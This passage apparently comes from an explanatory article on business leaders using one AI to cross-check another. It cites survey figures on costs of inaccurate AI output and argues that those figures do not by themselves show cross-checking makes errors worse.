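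GeekWire raises a broader doubt about whether organisations are ready for AI to review AI before any person sees the result. Woollacott was blunter in November 2026, calling UK business leaders' practice of cross-checking one AI with another "an accident waiting to happen". In the GWI survey she reports, 84% of leaders had seen at least one negative consequence of inaccurate AI output in their business. Leaders reported delays (36%), customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%) after decisions based on wrong or misleading AI insights.

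Those figures show that AI errors are costly, but not that cross-checking makes them worse. To show that, the survey would need to separate errors a second AI had approved from errors nobody had checked. The criticism is strongest against leaders who treat the second AI's agreement as a reason not to check the source. Someone who uses its objections to decide what to look up is much better off, even if the second AI is often wrong.
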